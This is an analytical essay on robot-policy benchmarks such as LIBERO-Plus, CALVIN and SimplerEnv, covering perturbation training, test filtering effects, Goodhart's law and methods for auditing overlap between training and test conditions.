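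The camera result does not depend on the baseline in this way. OFT-Plus beat the better of the two baselines in every suite, by 10 points in Spatial, 27 in Object, 32 in Goal and 42 in Long. The sensor noise results are less consistent. OFT-Plus beat both baselines in three suites, but in Spatial it scored 86.3% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 96.3%, even though noise was one of the perturbation types OFT-Plus was trained on. With 351 noise variants in that suite, a ten-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

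Layout is partly held out, since the training scenes had added objects but no moved targets. OFT-Plus gains 8.9 points over OFT_m and 3.4 over OpenVLA-OFT. Its published layout score combines the two kinds of change, so it doesn't show whether the policy got any better at finding a moved target. In Goal, OFT-Plus scored 53.9% on layout, compared with 59.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, though sampling error might explain that difference.

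For choosing a policy for the tasks of a single suite, the right baseline for OFT-Plus is the policy fine-tuned on that suite. Measuring what the perturbed data contributed requires a baseline that differs from OFT-Plus only in that data. Even OFT_m doesn't meet this condition, because OFT-Plus received 100,000 further updates. A proper control would start from the same weights as OFT-Plus and train for just as long on unperturbed replays of the same demonstrations. If it also reached 30% with changed starting poses, the 8.6 points would have come from the extra training. Training both policies several times would show how much of the difference between them is due to chance. The table in Fei and colleagues contains no such control, so I would treat the perturbed data's effect on performance with changed starting poses as unknown rather than as a small success.

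### What the filter may have done to the baseline

OFT_m's success rate on changed starting poses fell from 30.6% before the filtering to 21.7% after it, the largest fall for this perturbation type among the ten policies in the original analysis. OFT-Plus scored 30.3% on the filtered test, almost the same as OFT_m's unfiltered score, so the filter might have created OFT-Plus's gain over OFT_m.

The mechanism may be a selection effect. If OFT_m was one of the baselines used for filtering, each of its successes, including those that were partly luck, made a variant more likely to be removed. OFT-Plus did not influence the selection. The resulting test would be somewhat harder for OFT_m than for a new policy of equal skill. This is an inference, since Fei and colleagues do not specify which baselines decided the filtering or how OFT-Plus performed on the full set of candidates.

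The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the filter's effect. Of the 2,000 candidates with changed starting poses, the filter removed 450. OFT_m solved about 612 of the 2,000 and about 336 of the 1,550 that remained. If both scores come from comparable runs on the same candidates, it solved about 276 of the 450 removed, or 61%. If OFT-Plus would also have solved 61% of them, its score on the full set would be 37.3%, and the gain would shrink from 8.6 to 6.7 points. For the gain to vanish, OFT-Plus would have to solve only 32% of the removed candidates, barely more than the 30% it solved among the harder ones that remained. That seems unlikely, so the filter probably enlarged the gain but wasn't its main cause.

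The same selection effect would also have lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score, which fell from 37.2% to 31.9% but stayed above OFT-Plus's. Filtering therefore doesn't explain why OFT-Plus scored lower.

For some other types, the choice of variants shifted scores by more than the training did. OFT_m's score on changed backgrounds rose from 83.6% to 91.0% between the two versions of the test, presumably because the balancing changed the mix of room and work-surface textures. That 7.4-point rise is more than twice the 2.9 points that OFT-Plus gained on backgrounds. Running both policies on a fresh, unfiltered sample of each type would avoid this problem, though it would require running many episodes that both policies solve.

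### The claim about unseen variations

Fei and colleagues conclude that the training makes the policy more robust to "a wide range of unseen environmental variations", and add on their project page that the training conditions "differ substantially from the evaluation scenarios". Both statements are about settings. The exact scenes were new to the policy, but most of the mechanisms that altered them were not, so the test mainly measures the first of the five steps, success on a new instance of a trained type.

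The evidence for that narrower claim is good, at least for the camera, where the gain is large in every suite and with either baseline. The broader claim, that the policy now handles changes it wasn't trained for, depends on the starting-pose results and an unknown part of the layout score, which neither support it nor rule it out.

The paper and the project page also overstate OFT-Plus's lead under camera changes. Both say it beat the next best model by 37.2 percentage points, but that is its gain over OFT_m, whose 55.6% was only the third-best camera score among the baselines. The best was 65.1%, from π0-fast, a variant of π0 that represents motions as compressed tokens, so the lead is actually 27.7 points. This is still large, but π0-fast reached its score without any perturbation training on LIBERO. It isn't clear why π0-fast did so well. Fei and colleagues credit the diverse training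 data of the π0 models, but π0 itself scored 13.8% on the same variants.

Their statement that OFT-Plus outperforms all baselines on nearly all perturbation types is accurate. The exception is the starting pose, where five of the ten baselines scored higher. The best of them, UniVLA, scored 46.2% there but only 1.8% under camera changes.

### When incomplete recovery means a harder task

Recovery may be below 100% because the perturbed tasks are harder, rather than because the policy failed to generalize. An earlier experiment shows how these two explanations can be confused. Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) built *THE COLOSSEUM*, a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks with 14 kinds of perturbation, including changes to the colour, size and mass of objects, the lighting and the camera position, as well as added objects. One of the policies they trained was PerAct, which converts images with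 depth information into a three-dimensional grid and predicts the gripper's next key position. After training on 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task, PerAct succeeded in about 34.5% of ordinary episodes, but in only 6.4% when all the perturbations were applied at once.

They also trained PerAct on 100 demonstrations per task with all the perturbations switched on. Success under the combined perturbations rose by 21.1 points, to 27.5%. This recovered 75% of the success lost to the perturbations and left PerAct 7 points below its unperturbed level. Training and test covered the same kinds of change, so a failure to transfer to new kinds cannot explain the shortfall. Wrong motions in the training data are also an unlikely cause, because a scripted planner computed each demonstration for its own scene.

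Pumacay and colleagues conclude that the perturbations make the tasks harder, which is plausible. Coloured light can make an object difficult to tell from the table, an added object can hide the target or block the way to it, and a heavier block needs a different push. Even a policy that had learned everything the demonstrations could teach might succeed less often in a perturbed scene than in a clean one.

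The experiment doesn't establish this, however. The perturbed training set had the same 100 demonstrations per task as the ordinary one, but they covered a far wider range of scenes, so PerAct may have had too few examples of each. Repeating the training with 200, 400 and 800 perturbed demonstrations would help separate the explanations. If the score levelled off below 34.5%, the tasks would probably be harder for PerAct, and if it kept rising, the original set had too few demonstrations. The remaining 7-point gap is also fairly uncertain. Each score comes from 500 episodes and one training run, so the gap has a standard error of roughly 3 points, not counting variation between runs.

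A fairer measure of recovery would replace the unperturbed success rate u with c, the best success rate any policy could reach on the perturbed tasks. Nobody knows c exactly, but every policy that attempts the same variants provides a lower bound. *ΔWAM* (2026), fine-tuned only on the official LIBERO demonstrations, succeeded on 96.2% of the starting-pose variants in LIBERO-Plus, and *E0.5* (2026), which also trained without the perturbations, succeeded on 83.7%. With c = 96.2%, OFT-Plus's recovery is 12% instead of 11%. The difficulty of these variants therefore explains almost none of OFT-Plus's shortfall on them, though doing better may require a different kind of policy.

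The ceiling c could matter for wording changes, because no policy can reliably guess what the vaguest rewritten instructions mean. *ΔWAM* scored 91.2% on wording changes, the best result in its comparison. If that were the true ceiling, OFT-Plus would have recovered 47% of the avoidable loss instead of 29%. The real figure is probably between the two.

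## Why a score can rise without the ability it stands for

Most of OFT-Plus's gain came under camera changes, which its training data covered. How much of such a gain carries over outside the test depends on how the developer raised the score and how closely the test resembles the robot's working conditions.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart's law began as a quip about monetary policy. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, traces it to his work at the Bank of England, where around 1970 he found a stable relation between Britain's money supply, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this relation to argue that interest rates alone could control the money supply, so direct limits on lending could be dropped. Banks then competed for deposits by paying more interest, money grew far faster than the relation predicted, and the relation broke down within a couple of years. Similar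 relations failed in other countries, and they almost always failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart put the observation in a footnote to a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in July 1975.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses audits of British universities. Neither her wording nor Goodhart's original implies that what is being measured gets worse. Teaching could improve after an audit while the ratings became a poorer guide to which universities teach well.

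*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can affect the same benchmark.

In the regressional form, a score M is the true quality G plus random error, so the highest of several scores tends to include error in its favour. Some of the error in robot scores comes from the success check. *SPECOLA* (2026) shows two attempts at a LIBERO task to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. The pudding ends up in nearly the same place both times, slightly inside the basket, but one attempt passes by 0.056 millimetres and the other fails by 14.9 millimetres. Chance also matters when developers choose among checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved during training. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 95%. Over 500 episodes, each score has a standard error of about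 one point, so the highest of the ten scores will average about 96.5%, even though that checkpoint is no better than the rest.

Jiang and colleagues openly chose checkpoints by their test scores when they evaluated their small network on LIBERO, which has no separate validation set. The best checkpoints averaged 97.6% over the four suites, and the final ones averaged 95.1%. On Goal and Long the gap was at least 4 points, which is more than luck would usually produce, so some checkpoints probably were better than others.

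Regressional error exaggerates quality, but it rarely makes a high score a sign of low quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, the highest scores can go with lower quality. That result doesn't apply directly to success rates, because they lie between 0 and 100%, which limits the size of the errors.

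Extremal effects appear when a score reaches a range where its earlier relation to quality no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, compares this to extrapolation and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional form. SimplerEnv, a benchmark that reproduces real robot set-ups in simulation, offers a possible example. Jiang and colleagues tested four policies on its block-stacking task and measured success rates of 20.8%, 25.3%, 44.8% and 59.7%. When the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, the rates were 22.2%, 20.8%, 27.4% and 31.3%, so the stronger policies lost most of their lead. Jiang and colleagues point out that a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so these policies may act as if every block sits on the table. If so, the higher scores on the official task came partly from fitting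 one table height.

The causal form occurs when someone raises the score in a way that leaves the quality unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who drills general test-taking skills, after which the results of two tests may agree less than they used to. For a robot, suppose that policies which cope with moved cameras also tend to cope with slippery objects, because both require the policy to correct its motion as it goes. Training on moved cameras could raise the camera score without improving those corrections, and the score would then no longer predict success with slippery objects. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) describes a related problem in ordinary benchmarks, where a successful pick can show that the policy moves skilfully but not that it used the instruction to find the object.

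Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects can occur even when someone only chooses among finished policies. Perturbation training changes the policy itself, so its most direct risk is the causal Goodhart effect.

Adversarial effects require a second party with its own aims. Benchmark builders want better robots, but the researchers who submit results also want something publishable. Jiang and colleagues observe that researchers choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods to them, so almost every new paper has the best score on every benchmark it includes. This can happen without anyone cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such responses to the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. The comparison is a little unfair to perturbation training, because demonstrations with moved cameras may be useful in themselves.

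### How far a benchmark result carries

The philosopher Müller (2019) made a version of this argument about robotics before VLAs existed. In *Measuring progress in robotics*, he calls it "measure-target confusion" when people mistake progress on a benchmark for the progress it is supposed to track. He recalls a senior speech-recognition researcher who valued the field's shared benchmarks but thought they had also stifled it, because systems were "designed to the test" and researchers ignored information outside it, such as gestures and facial expressions in video. Müller recommends combining benchmarks with real-life testing and qualitative judgment.

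He also makes a stronger claim, that performance on a benchmark doesn't support any inference to a different context. For example, we can't infer how a self-driving car would drive in traffic from its speed on an empty racing track. This is too strong as a general rule. Müller himself accepts that an industrial robot will weld as fast in the next factory if the conditions are the same, and that progress on a good measure implies at least some progress towards the target. If the conditions are only partly the same, some of the result should still carry over.

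A small model makes "partly" more precise. Let pₖ be a policy's success rate under perturbation type k. The benchmark score is B = Σ wₖpₖ, where wₖ is the weight of type k in the test. What the user cares about is U = Σ vₖpₖ, where vₖ is the share of episodes in actual use that involve type k. Both sets of weights add up to 1, and wₖ is zero for types that the test leaves out. If training changes each success rate by dₖ, then

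ΔB − ΔU = Σ (wₖ − vₖ)dₖ.

The score overstates the improvement when the gains fall mainly on types that have more weight in the test than in use.

Now suppose that the training covers exactly the types in the test and raises success on each by the same amount g, which is positive. Let V be the share of use that these types make up. Let r be the transfer ratio, so that success on all other types changes by rg on average, weighted by how often they occur. This gives

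ΔB = g and ΔU = [V + (1 − V)r]g.

The benchmark score and performance in use both rise when r is greater than −V/(1 − V). At or below that value, only the benchmark score rises. With no transfer (r = 0), the gain in use is Vg, so the training still helps if the tested perturbations ever occur in use. The full gain carries over if r = 1 or if the robot never meets perturbations outside the tested types (V = 1).

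In an invented example, a robot in use has a shifted camera in 30% of its episodes and slippery objects in the other 70%, and the benchmark tests only camera shifts. Before training, the policy succeeds in 50% of episodes with a shifted camera and 60% with slippery objects, so its overall success rate in use is 57%. Training on camera shifts raises its success rate with a shifted camera to 90%.

| Success with slippery objects after training (invented) | Transfer ratio | Change in benchmark score (points) | Change in use (points) |
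|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.25 | +40 | +19 |
| 60% | 0 | +40 | +12 |
| 40% | −0.5 | +40 | −2 |

The benchmark gain is the same in all three cases. The policy would become worse overall only if its success with slippery objects fell by more than 17 points. OFT-Plus's transfer ratio was 0.77 or −0.14, depending on the baseline. If V were 30%, 84% or 20% of the gain would carry over, respectively, so both ratios are compatible with a real improvement. But both come from a single held-out type, and other types could behave differently.

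The model works equally well with finer divisions, such as separate weights for camera shifts of 10 and 60 degrees. V should then include only the settings where the gain occurs. The model assumes that each episode has one perturbation, which won't hold in real rooms.

Even when perturbation training improves a policy, it can make the benchmark score less informative. Suppose that each policy starts with the same success rate a on every perturbation type, and that the training adds t points on the tested types only. Then the benchmark score is B = a + t and the success rate in use is U = a + Vt, so U = B − (1 − V)t. Take two policies that both score 80% on the benchmark, one without perturbation training and one that gained 30 points from it, and let V be 30% again. In use, the first will succeed in 80% of episodes and the second in 59%. The second policy's success rate in use is 9 points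 higher than before the training, but a reader who treats the two scores alike will overestimate it by 21 points. To correct for this, the reader needs to know what the policy trained on.

### The audit of five benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues trace the problems they found to the same mismatch, in which benchmarks use an average over a fixed range of tests to represent success over a much broader range. They audited LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0, CALVIN (chains of instructions at a table) and RoboCasa (kitchen tasks). In one test, they trained versions of their small LIBERO network (0.09 billion parameters) for the other benchmarks. These versions started from an image encoder pretrained on ordinary pictures, with no pretraining on robot data. Only the SimplerEnv version received the wording of the instructions.

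| Benchmark | Small network | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average of four suites | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| CALVIN, new table scene | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 97.9% |

(The LIBERO figure in the last column averages the best result on each suite, from four different policies.) The network comes close to the best result only on LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues think that the wider variety of objects and scenes in RoboTwin 2.0 leaves less room for shortcuts.

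On RoboTwin, the small network trained on 50 clean and 500 randomized demonstrations per task and succeeded in 60.4% of clean episodes and 59.4% of randomized ones. π0.5, a much larger model, lost about 25 points to randomization when it had trained only on clean scenes. So a policy can nearly close the gap between clean and perturbed scenes without robot pretraining or any understanding of language. The gap shows how well the policy handles that particular randomization, but the network still failed in about 40% of episodes in both kinds of scene, so it lacked something the tasks require.

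The audit also examined claims of a new best score. Published averages are often not enough to tell whether a lead is statistically significant, because that also depends on which episodes each policy solved. Jiang and colleagues therefore checked whether each lead would be significant under every possible pattern of results behind the two averages. The lead passed this test for 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The remaining claims may still be right. But with 50 episodes per task, as in LIBERO, a lead of one or two episodes can't be significant at the 5% level under any pattern.

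### Fitting the sample or the distribution

A policy can overfit a benchmark in two ways. In sample overfitting, it does well on the benchmark's saved test cases but worse on new cases from the same distribution. In distribution overfitting, it does well throughout that narrow distribution but worse outside it.

In the most common version of the CALVIN benchmark, policies train in three table scenes and are tested in a fourth, where they attempt chains of five instructions. The score is the average number of tasks completed per chain. The blocks start in many positions and orientations during training, but always in the same ones during the test. Jiang and colleagues redrew the test's starting poses from within the training range. In a separate experiment, they kept the original poses and drew new chains from the official generator.

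| Policy | Official test | Redrawn block poses | New chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 4.18 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 3.14 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 2.30 |

New task chains made almost no difference to the scores, so there is little sign of sample overfitting. Jiang and colleagues found the same on LIBERO when they redrew its starting arrangements. Redrawing the poses in the chained tasks did make a large difference, particularly for X-VLA, which went from completing all five tasks in 709 of 1,000 chains to 459.

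Jiang and colleagues attribute the fall to distribution overfitting, since the new poses lie within the range the policies trained on. This is plausible, but the new poses may also be harder. The three policies lost 25%, 23% and 21% of their scores, and harder poses could also produce such similar losses. Testing a scripted controller that knows the exact position of every block could help separate the explanations. If it also completed fewer tasks with the redrawn poses, difficulty would account for part of the fall. It is also unclear how the policies came to fit the official poses, given that the training data vary them. Developers may have kept the methods and checkpoints that happened to work well on those poses.

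New LIBERO-Plus variants generated by the same program would have the same perturbation types and range of settings as the published test, so they could reveal sample overfitting but not distribution overfitting.

### Training beside the test

SimplerEnv is the clearest example of a score that depends on the training data. Policies normally train on BridgeData V2, which contains recordings from a real robot, and are then tested on a simulated copy of that robot. A high score suggests that a policy can cope with the difference only if it trained on real recordings alone, and the benchmark doesn't restrict training data.

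Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 scripted demonstrations for each of four tasks inside the simulator, five around each of the 24 official starting arrangements. They moved the objects by about 2.5 millimetres and turned them by up to 15 degrees. They then trained one 22-million-parameter network per task on these data. Together, the four networks solved 91 of the 96 test cases, or 94.8%. X-VLA, with 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining, had solved 92, or 95.8%.

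The 0.09-billion-parameter network, similar in design but trained on the real recordings, solved none. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since that network handled all four tasks and had to read the instructions. Jiang and colleagues also adjusted their demonstration generator until it produced a high-scoring policy, so 94.8% isn't an unbiased estimate of what this kind of training achieves. But it proves that a policy can score this high without any transfer from the real robot to the simulated one.

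They do not conclude that X-VLA or other high scorers lack ability. They use the analogy of a written driving test that someone can pass by memorizing the answer key. Passing such a test is poor evidence that a person can drive, but many people who pass are good drivers.

After a high score, the odds that a policy is capable equal the prior odds multiplied by P(high score | capable) / P(high score | not capable). A shortcut raises the denominator without changing the numerator. With invented numbers, if 95% of capable policies and 80% of incapable ones scored above some mark, passing it would raise the probability of ability from 50% to only 54%. A score below the mark would still be evidence against ability, because capable policies would rarely get one. Even when a shortcut exists, a particular policy may not use it. π0.5, for instance, kept most of its LIBERO success when Ide and colleagues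 moved the target object.

### When the test resembles the job

If a robot will face the test's perturbations in use, training on them is sound engineering. For example, if warehouse workers sometimes knock a robot arm's camera a few degrees out of place, the developer should train the arm on shifted cameras. Leaving them out to keep the test "unseen" would produce a worse robot. In that warehouse, it wouldn't matter much if the policy failed in fog.

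In the model, this is the case where V is close to 1. If the tested types account for 90% of use and the gain doesn't transfer to anything else, a 40-point gain on the benchmark still produces a 36-point gain in use. The developer then needs to show that V is high, but not that the policy became robust in general.

Logs of the robot's operation in its workplace could show how often the camera moves, how far, and what else goes wrong at the same time. The weights in LIBERO-Plus can't replace these logs because those weights come from filtering and balancing the test variants. The severities in training also have to match those in the workplace, since training with shifts of up to 10 degrees may not help when someone leaves the camera 30 degrees off. The simulated perturbation must also resemble the physical one closely enough for the training to help. A trial on the real arm, with someone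 deliberately moving the camera, would check this easily.

The rare remaining episodes may deserve more weight than their number suggests. U counts every failure equally, but dropping a parcel is much less serious than hitting a person. If an untested condition occurs in 2% of episodes and causes most of the serious accidents, even a V of 98% is a poor guide to whether the robot is safe to use. Multiplying each vₖ by the severity of a failure under that condition, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1, would correct for this. The weights can also weaken the case for perturbation training. If the camera never moved in a year of logs, training on camera shifts adds little for that robot, however much it raises the benchmark score.

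## Checking how close the training perturbations lie to the test

A high score on perturbed tasks is stronger evidence of robustness the further the test is from the training data. An overlap audit measures that distance. The auditor lists the perturbation types and parameter ranges used in training and in the test, checks that the two share no textures, objects or wordings, finds the training instance nearest to each test instance, and plots success against the distance between them.

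### Listing both sides

The list should come from the files that the policy trained on. *Libra-VLA* (2026) counts only 14,347 episodes in the LIBERO-Plus dataset, so the description by Fei and colleagues, summarized below, may cover trajectories that are missing from the public files.

| Perturbation | Test settings | Training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Up to twice the distance, shifts within cones of 15° to 75°, turns of 2° to 10° | Angles 5° away from those in the test |
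| Sensor noise | For example, Gaussian blur with a width of 1 to 10 and motion blur with a radius of 5 to 35 | Different values, by an unstated amount |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows on or off | Different values, with no stated check for overlap |
| Background | Textures from a collection of 950 | Additional textures, chosen to avoid overlap |
| Added objects | Objects from a pool of 416 | Objects and positions chosen to avoid overlap |
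| Instruction wording | Three kinds of rewrite | New rewrites, with no stated check for overlap |
| Moved or turned target | Random changes of position and angle | None |
| Robot starting pose | Joint angles changed by 0.1 to 0.5 | None |

Some of these settings can't be disjoint. Shadows are either on or off, so any training scene with shadows off matches the test scenes with shadows off on that setting. For noise, "different" settings could be nearly identical, such as blurs of width 9.5 and 10.

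Checking files or sentences for exact matches misses near-copies. If each of the 4,000 training trajectories with new wording had its own instruction, there would be about 100 training wordings per task, compared with 38 in the test. A language model that rewrites one short sentence 138 times will probably produce near-copies, such as "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove" and the same sentence with "ensure" in place of "make sure". To find them, an auditor can sort pairs of training and test instructions by the number of words they share and read the closest ones. Textures also need a check for near-copies, because two brick walls from different files may look alike.

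The same program also generated both the training and test scenes. Even when the settings differ, the scenes share whatever the program keeps fixed, including the renderer, the formula for fog and the 40 underlying tasks. A policy could learn to handle fog made with this formula but not fog in general.

For the trained types, the separation therefore reaches only the first of the five steps, a new instance of a trained type. Fei and colleagues don't say that the training perturbations were milder than the test ones, so there is no basis for claiming the second step, higher severity. Only changed starting poses reach the third step, along with moved targets if they count as a separate type.

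### Distance to the nearest training instance

A single figure for the whole test, such as 5 degrees, can hide large differences between test instances. The nearest-instance distance gives each one its own value. If a test instance x has parameters xⱼ and a training instance z of the same type has parameters zⱼ, then

D(x) = min over z of √(Σⱼ ((xⱼ − zⱼ)/sⱼ)²).

The scales sⱼ make changes in different units comparable, such as angles in degrees and camera distances. One reasonable choice for sⱼ is the change that lowers the policy's success rate by ten percentage points before any perturbation training. A distance of 1 then means a gap large enough to have noticeably lowered the original policy's success rate.

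Distance is easy to measure for the target object's position because it needs only one unit. The test positions in LIBERO's Object suite lie within 0.48 centimetres of a demonstrated position, while Ide and colleagues' new placements lie 2.1 to 12 centimetres away.

They also fine-tuned π0.5 on single tasks, using 200 scripted demonstrations that began from the same saved arrangements as the test. On one task, success in the standard test stayed at 100%, but success at feasible new placements fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. On another, the standard score rose from 97.5% to 100%, while success at new placements fell from 97.1% to 6.8%. A test that nearly matches the training data can therefore miss a severe loss at placements a few centimetres away. Fine-tuning doesn't always cause so large a loss. With LIBERO's human demonstrations, it lowered success at new placements by only 6.6 points on average.

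The last step of the audit is to group the test instances by D and plot each group's success rate. If success falls steeply with distance, the policy has probably learned to handle little beyond perturbations close to its training instances. But instances far from the training data are often more severe, which could also explain the fall. Plotting the same groups for the policy before perturbation training gives a first check on whether severity is the cause.

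### Is five degrees a real gap?

The cost of a small camera move is known for OpenVLA-OFT, which saw a single external camera position during its LIBERO fine-tuning. The distance to the nearest training instance is then just the distance that the camera has moved. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, a benchmark of changes to the robot's hardware and set-up, moved this camera around the scene in five stages and also changed its distance. The averages over the four suites are:

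| Camera moved around the scene by | Distance multiplied or divided by | OpenVLA-OFT success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 96.6 |
| 5° | 1.05 | 93.9 |
| 10° | 1.1 | 85.1 |
| 20° | 1.2 | 55.7 |
| 35° | 1.4 | 32.3 |
| 50° | 1.6 | 28.0 |

Moving the camera by 5 degrees lowers the score by 2.7 points, and turning it in place by 5 degrees lowers the score by 3.4. Moving it by 10 degrees lowers the score by about 11 points, so the offset in LIBERO-Plus is only about half a unit on the ten-point scale above.

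Testing a policy at cameras 5 degrees from a trained position can't distinguish interpolation between known views from broader robustness. Suppose a policy learned many separate camera positions from perturbation training and handled small moves from each as well as OpenVLA-OFT handles small moves from the standard one. It would succeed in about 94% of episodes at a 5-degree offset, close to the 92.8% that OFT-Plus scored on the camera variants. A policy with much broader robustness to viewpoint changes could easily have the same score.

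This estimate assumes that the policy tolerates camera movement equally well from every position. A 5-degree move might lower the score more when the camera is already at a steep angle. It is also unclear whether the offset applies to the horizontal and vertical angles at once. If it does, the camera could be about 7 degrees from its nearest training position. Based on the table, that would still lower OpenVLA-OFT's score by well under 11 points.

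Choosing test cameras 5 degrees away from the training cameras separates the two sets roughly as much as a random split would. If n points lie at random on a surface of area A, a new point is on average about ½√(A/n) from the nearest one. A cone that extends 75 degrees to every side of the standard view covers an area of 4.66 on a sphere of radius 1. With 100 training cameras, the average gap is therefore ½√(4.66/100) = 0.108 radians, or about 6 degrees.

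The same offset can be much harder for another policy. X-VLA's success fell from 97.6% to 74.9% with the 5-degree move, and from 97.8% to 37.6% in the Object suite. If X-VLA scored above 90% from 5 degrees away after the LIBERO-Plus training, that would be better evidence of a wider tolerance than OFT-Plus's score. Each policy has to be tested before its perturbation training to find out whether an offset is large enough for it.

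The published LIBERO-Plus results can't provide the plot of success against distance for camera angles. If every test angle is 5 degrees from a training angle, all the points lie at the same distance. A more informative experiment would leave a gap in the training range. One policy could train with the camera 0 to 20 and 40 to 60 degrees to the left, and a second could train across the whole range. Both would then be tested at 22, 26 and 30 degrees. If the first policy fell further behind the second towards the middle of the gap, its robustness would be limited to angles near those it trained on. Testing both policies at the same angles also removes the effect of severity.

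### Comparing types that share no parameter

Fog and motion blur have no parameter in common, so we can't measure the distance between them by subtracting parameter values. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) addressed this problem in image recognition, before VLAs existed. It compares augmentations, which alter the training images, with corruptions, which alter the test images, by their effects on the features that a fixed network computes.

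For an alteration t, let f(t) be the average of h(t(x)) − h(x) over many images x, where h(x) is the list of features for image x. This gives the average direction and size of the shift that the alteration causes. The distance between a training augmentation A and a test corruption C is then

d(A, C) = min over samples a from A of ‖f(a) − f̄(C)‖,

where f̄(C) is the average of f over the settings of the corruption. They take the minimum because a varied training set needs only some examples that resemble the corruption. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two features, that fog shifts the features by (4, 0), while the training set contains a lighting change that shifts them by (3, 1) and a blur that shifts them by (0, 5). The nearest training sample is √2 ≈ 1.4 away from fog. The average of the two samples is (1.5, 3), which is 3.9 away, and it would wrongly suggest that the training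 set has nothing like fog in it.

Mintun and colleagues found that augmentations generally helped most on corruptions close to them by this measure. They then built new corruptions dissimilar to those in the standard benchmark, and several augmentation methods that had scored well on the benchmark did noticeably worse on the new ones. Cui and colleagues' robot tests show a similar pattern, with OFT-Plus improving on changes to the external camera but hardly at all on other kinds of change. These tests support the finding only loosely, because Cui and colleagues did not measure feature distances.

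For a robot policy, an auditor could apply the training and test perturbations to separate copies of frames from the original demonstrations, then compare their features in the vision encoder. The encoder should be the version from before perturbation training. Training on fog may teach it to give foggy and clear images nearly the same features, and measuring with the trained encoder would then understate how far fog is from other perturbations.

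The measure covers only the images. Moving a bowl by 5 centimetres changes few pixels and may barely shift the features, but the arm has to move differently. Fog, by contrast, can change every pixel without changing the correct motion. For moved targets and changed starting poses, the audit therefore also needs to compare the correct motions, which a scripted controller with access to the object positions could supply.

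### Leaks outside the parameter list

Even when the training and test parameters don't overlap at all, the test can give the policy information, or an obstacle, that the parameter list doesn't mention. For example, LIBERO-Plus instructions include perturbation text, which *MiniWAM* says comes from the names of the task files. *MiniWAM* leaves this text out of its evaluation.

If the training instructions also contained such text, a policy could learn that "view 0 0 100 0" goes with a certain camera position and adjust its motions without working out the viewpoint from the image. This doesn't seem to have happened with OFT-Plus. When Ide and colleagues removed the text, OFT-Plus's success rate changed by at most 1.0 point in any suite, so the text explains almost none of its gain.

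The version of SmolVLA trained on LIBERO-Plus data had the opposite problem, since the added text made it fail. To test whether the camera parameters were the cause, Ide and colleagues replaced them with the same number of ordinary words, such as "perhaps" and "otherwise", on 100 Object variants. Success was 10.0% with the original text, 62.3% without it and 11.3% with the filler. The policy therefore failed because of extra words in general, not the camera parameters in particular, presumably because its training instructions lacked the added text. The 10.0% is not evidence that visual robustness training failed.

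*RageVLA* (2026) describes a related fault in LIBERO-PRO. When the benchmark changes the task, the new instruction is in the task file, but the usual software takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. The policy therefore receives the old instruction and fails if it follows it. In an independent test that *RageVLA* cites, π0.5 succeeded in 4% of the changed tasks with instructions from the file names and 26% with the correct ones. Some of LIBERO-PRO's near-zero scores on changed tasks may come from this fault rather than memorized motions. The fault doesn't affect the tests that only move objects.

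Printing the exact text that reaches the policy would reveal both faults. *MiniWAM* stores the released instruction, the cleaned one and the original LIBERO instruction for every LIBERO-Plus variant. It also records the exact version of the benchmark's code and assets, so another team can check what the policy was tested on.

The software can also change which instances a policy is tested on. Ide and colleagues found that one version of LeRobot, a widely used robot-learning library, skips a starting arrangement after each success. The arrangements tested then depend on how well the policy does, so two policies may be tested on different ones. A log of the instances that ran is enough to detect this.

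### Choosing checkpoints on the test set

A developer can also fit a policy to LIBERO-Plus without training on any of its variants, by using test scores to choose the checkpoint, the learning rate or the mix of training perturbations. Comparing the parameters of the training and test perturbations will not reveal this.

The variation between training runs gives a rough idea of how large the effect is. *GenPA* (2026), which turns an image generator into a robot policy, reports the LIBERO-Plus scores of three training runs for each of several designs. The standard deviation was 1.3 points for one design and 2.1 for another. The best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting only the best would add roughly 1.1 points for the first design and 1.7 for the second. These amounts are small compared with OFT-Plus's camera gain of 37.2 points, but not compared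 with its lighting gain of 2.2 points.

Developers have an understandable reason to choose between policies by their scores on the perturbed test, because ordinary LIBERO scores are a poor guide to robustness. In *GenPA*, one policy learned to predict the current depth of each point in the image as an extra training task, and another learned to predict future depth. The second scored slightly higher than the first on LIBERO (98.0% against 97.9%) but lower on LIBERO-Plus (74.5% against 76.7%), so choosing by LIBERO score would have meant picking the less robust policy.

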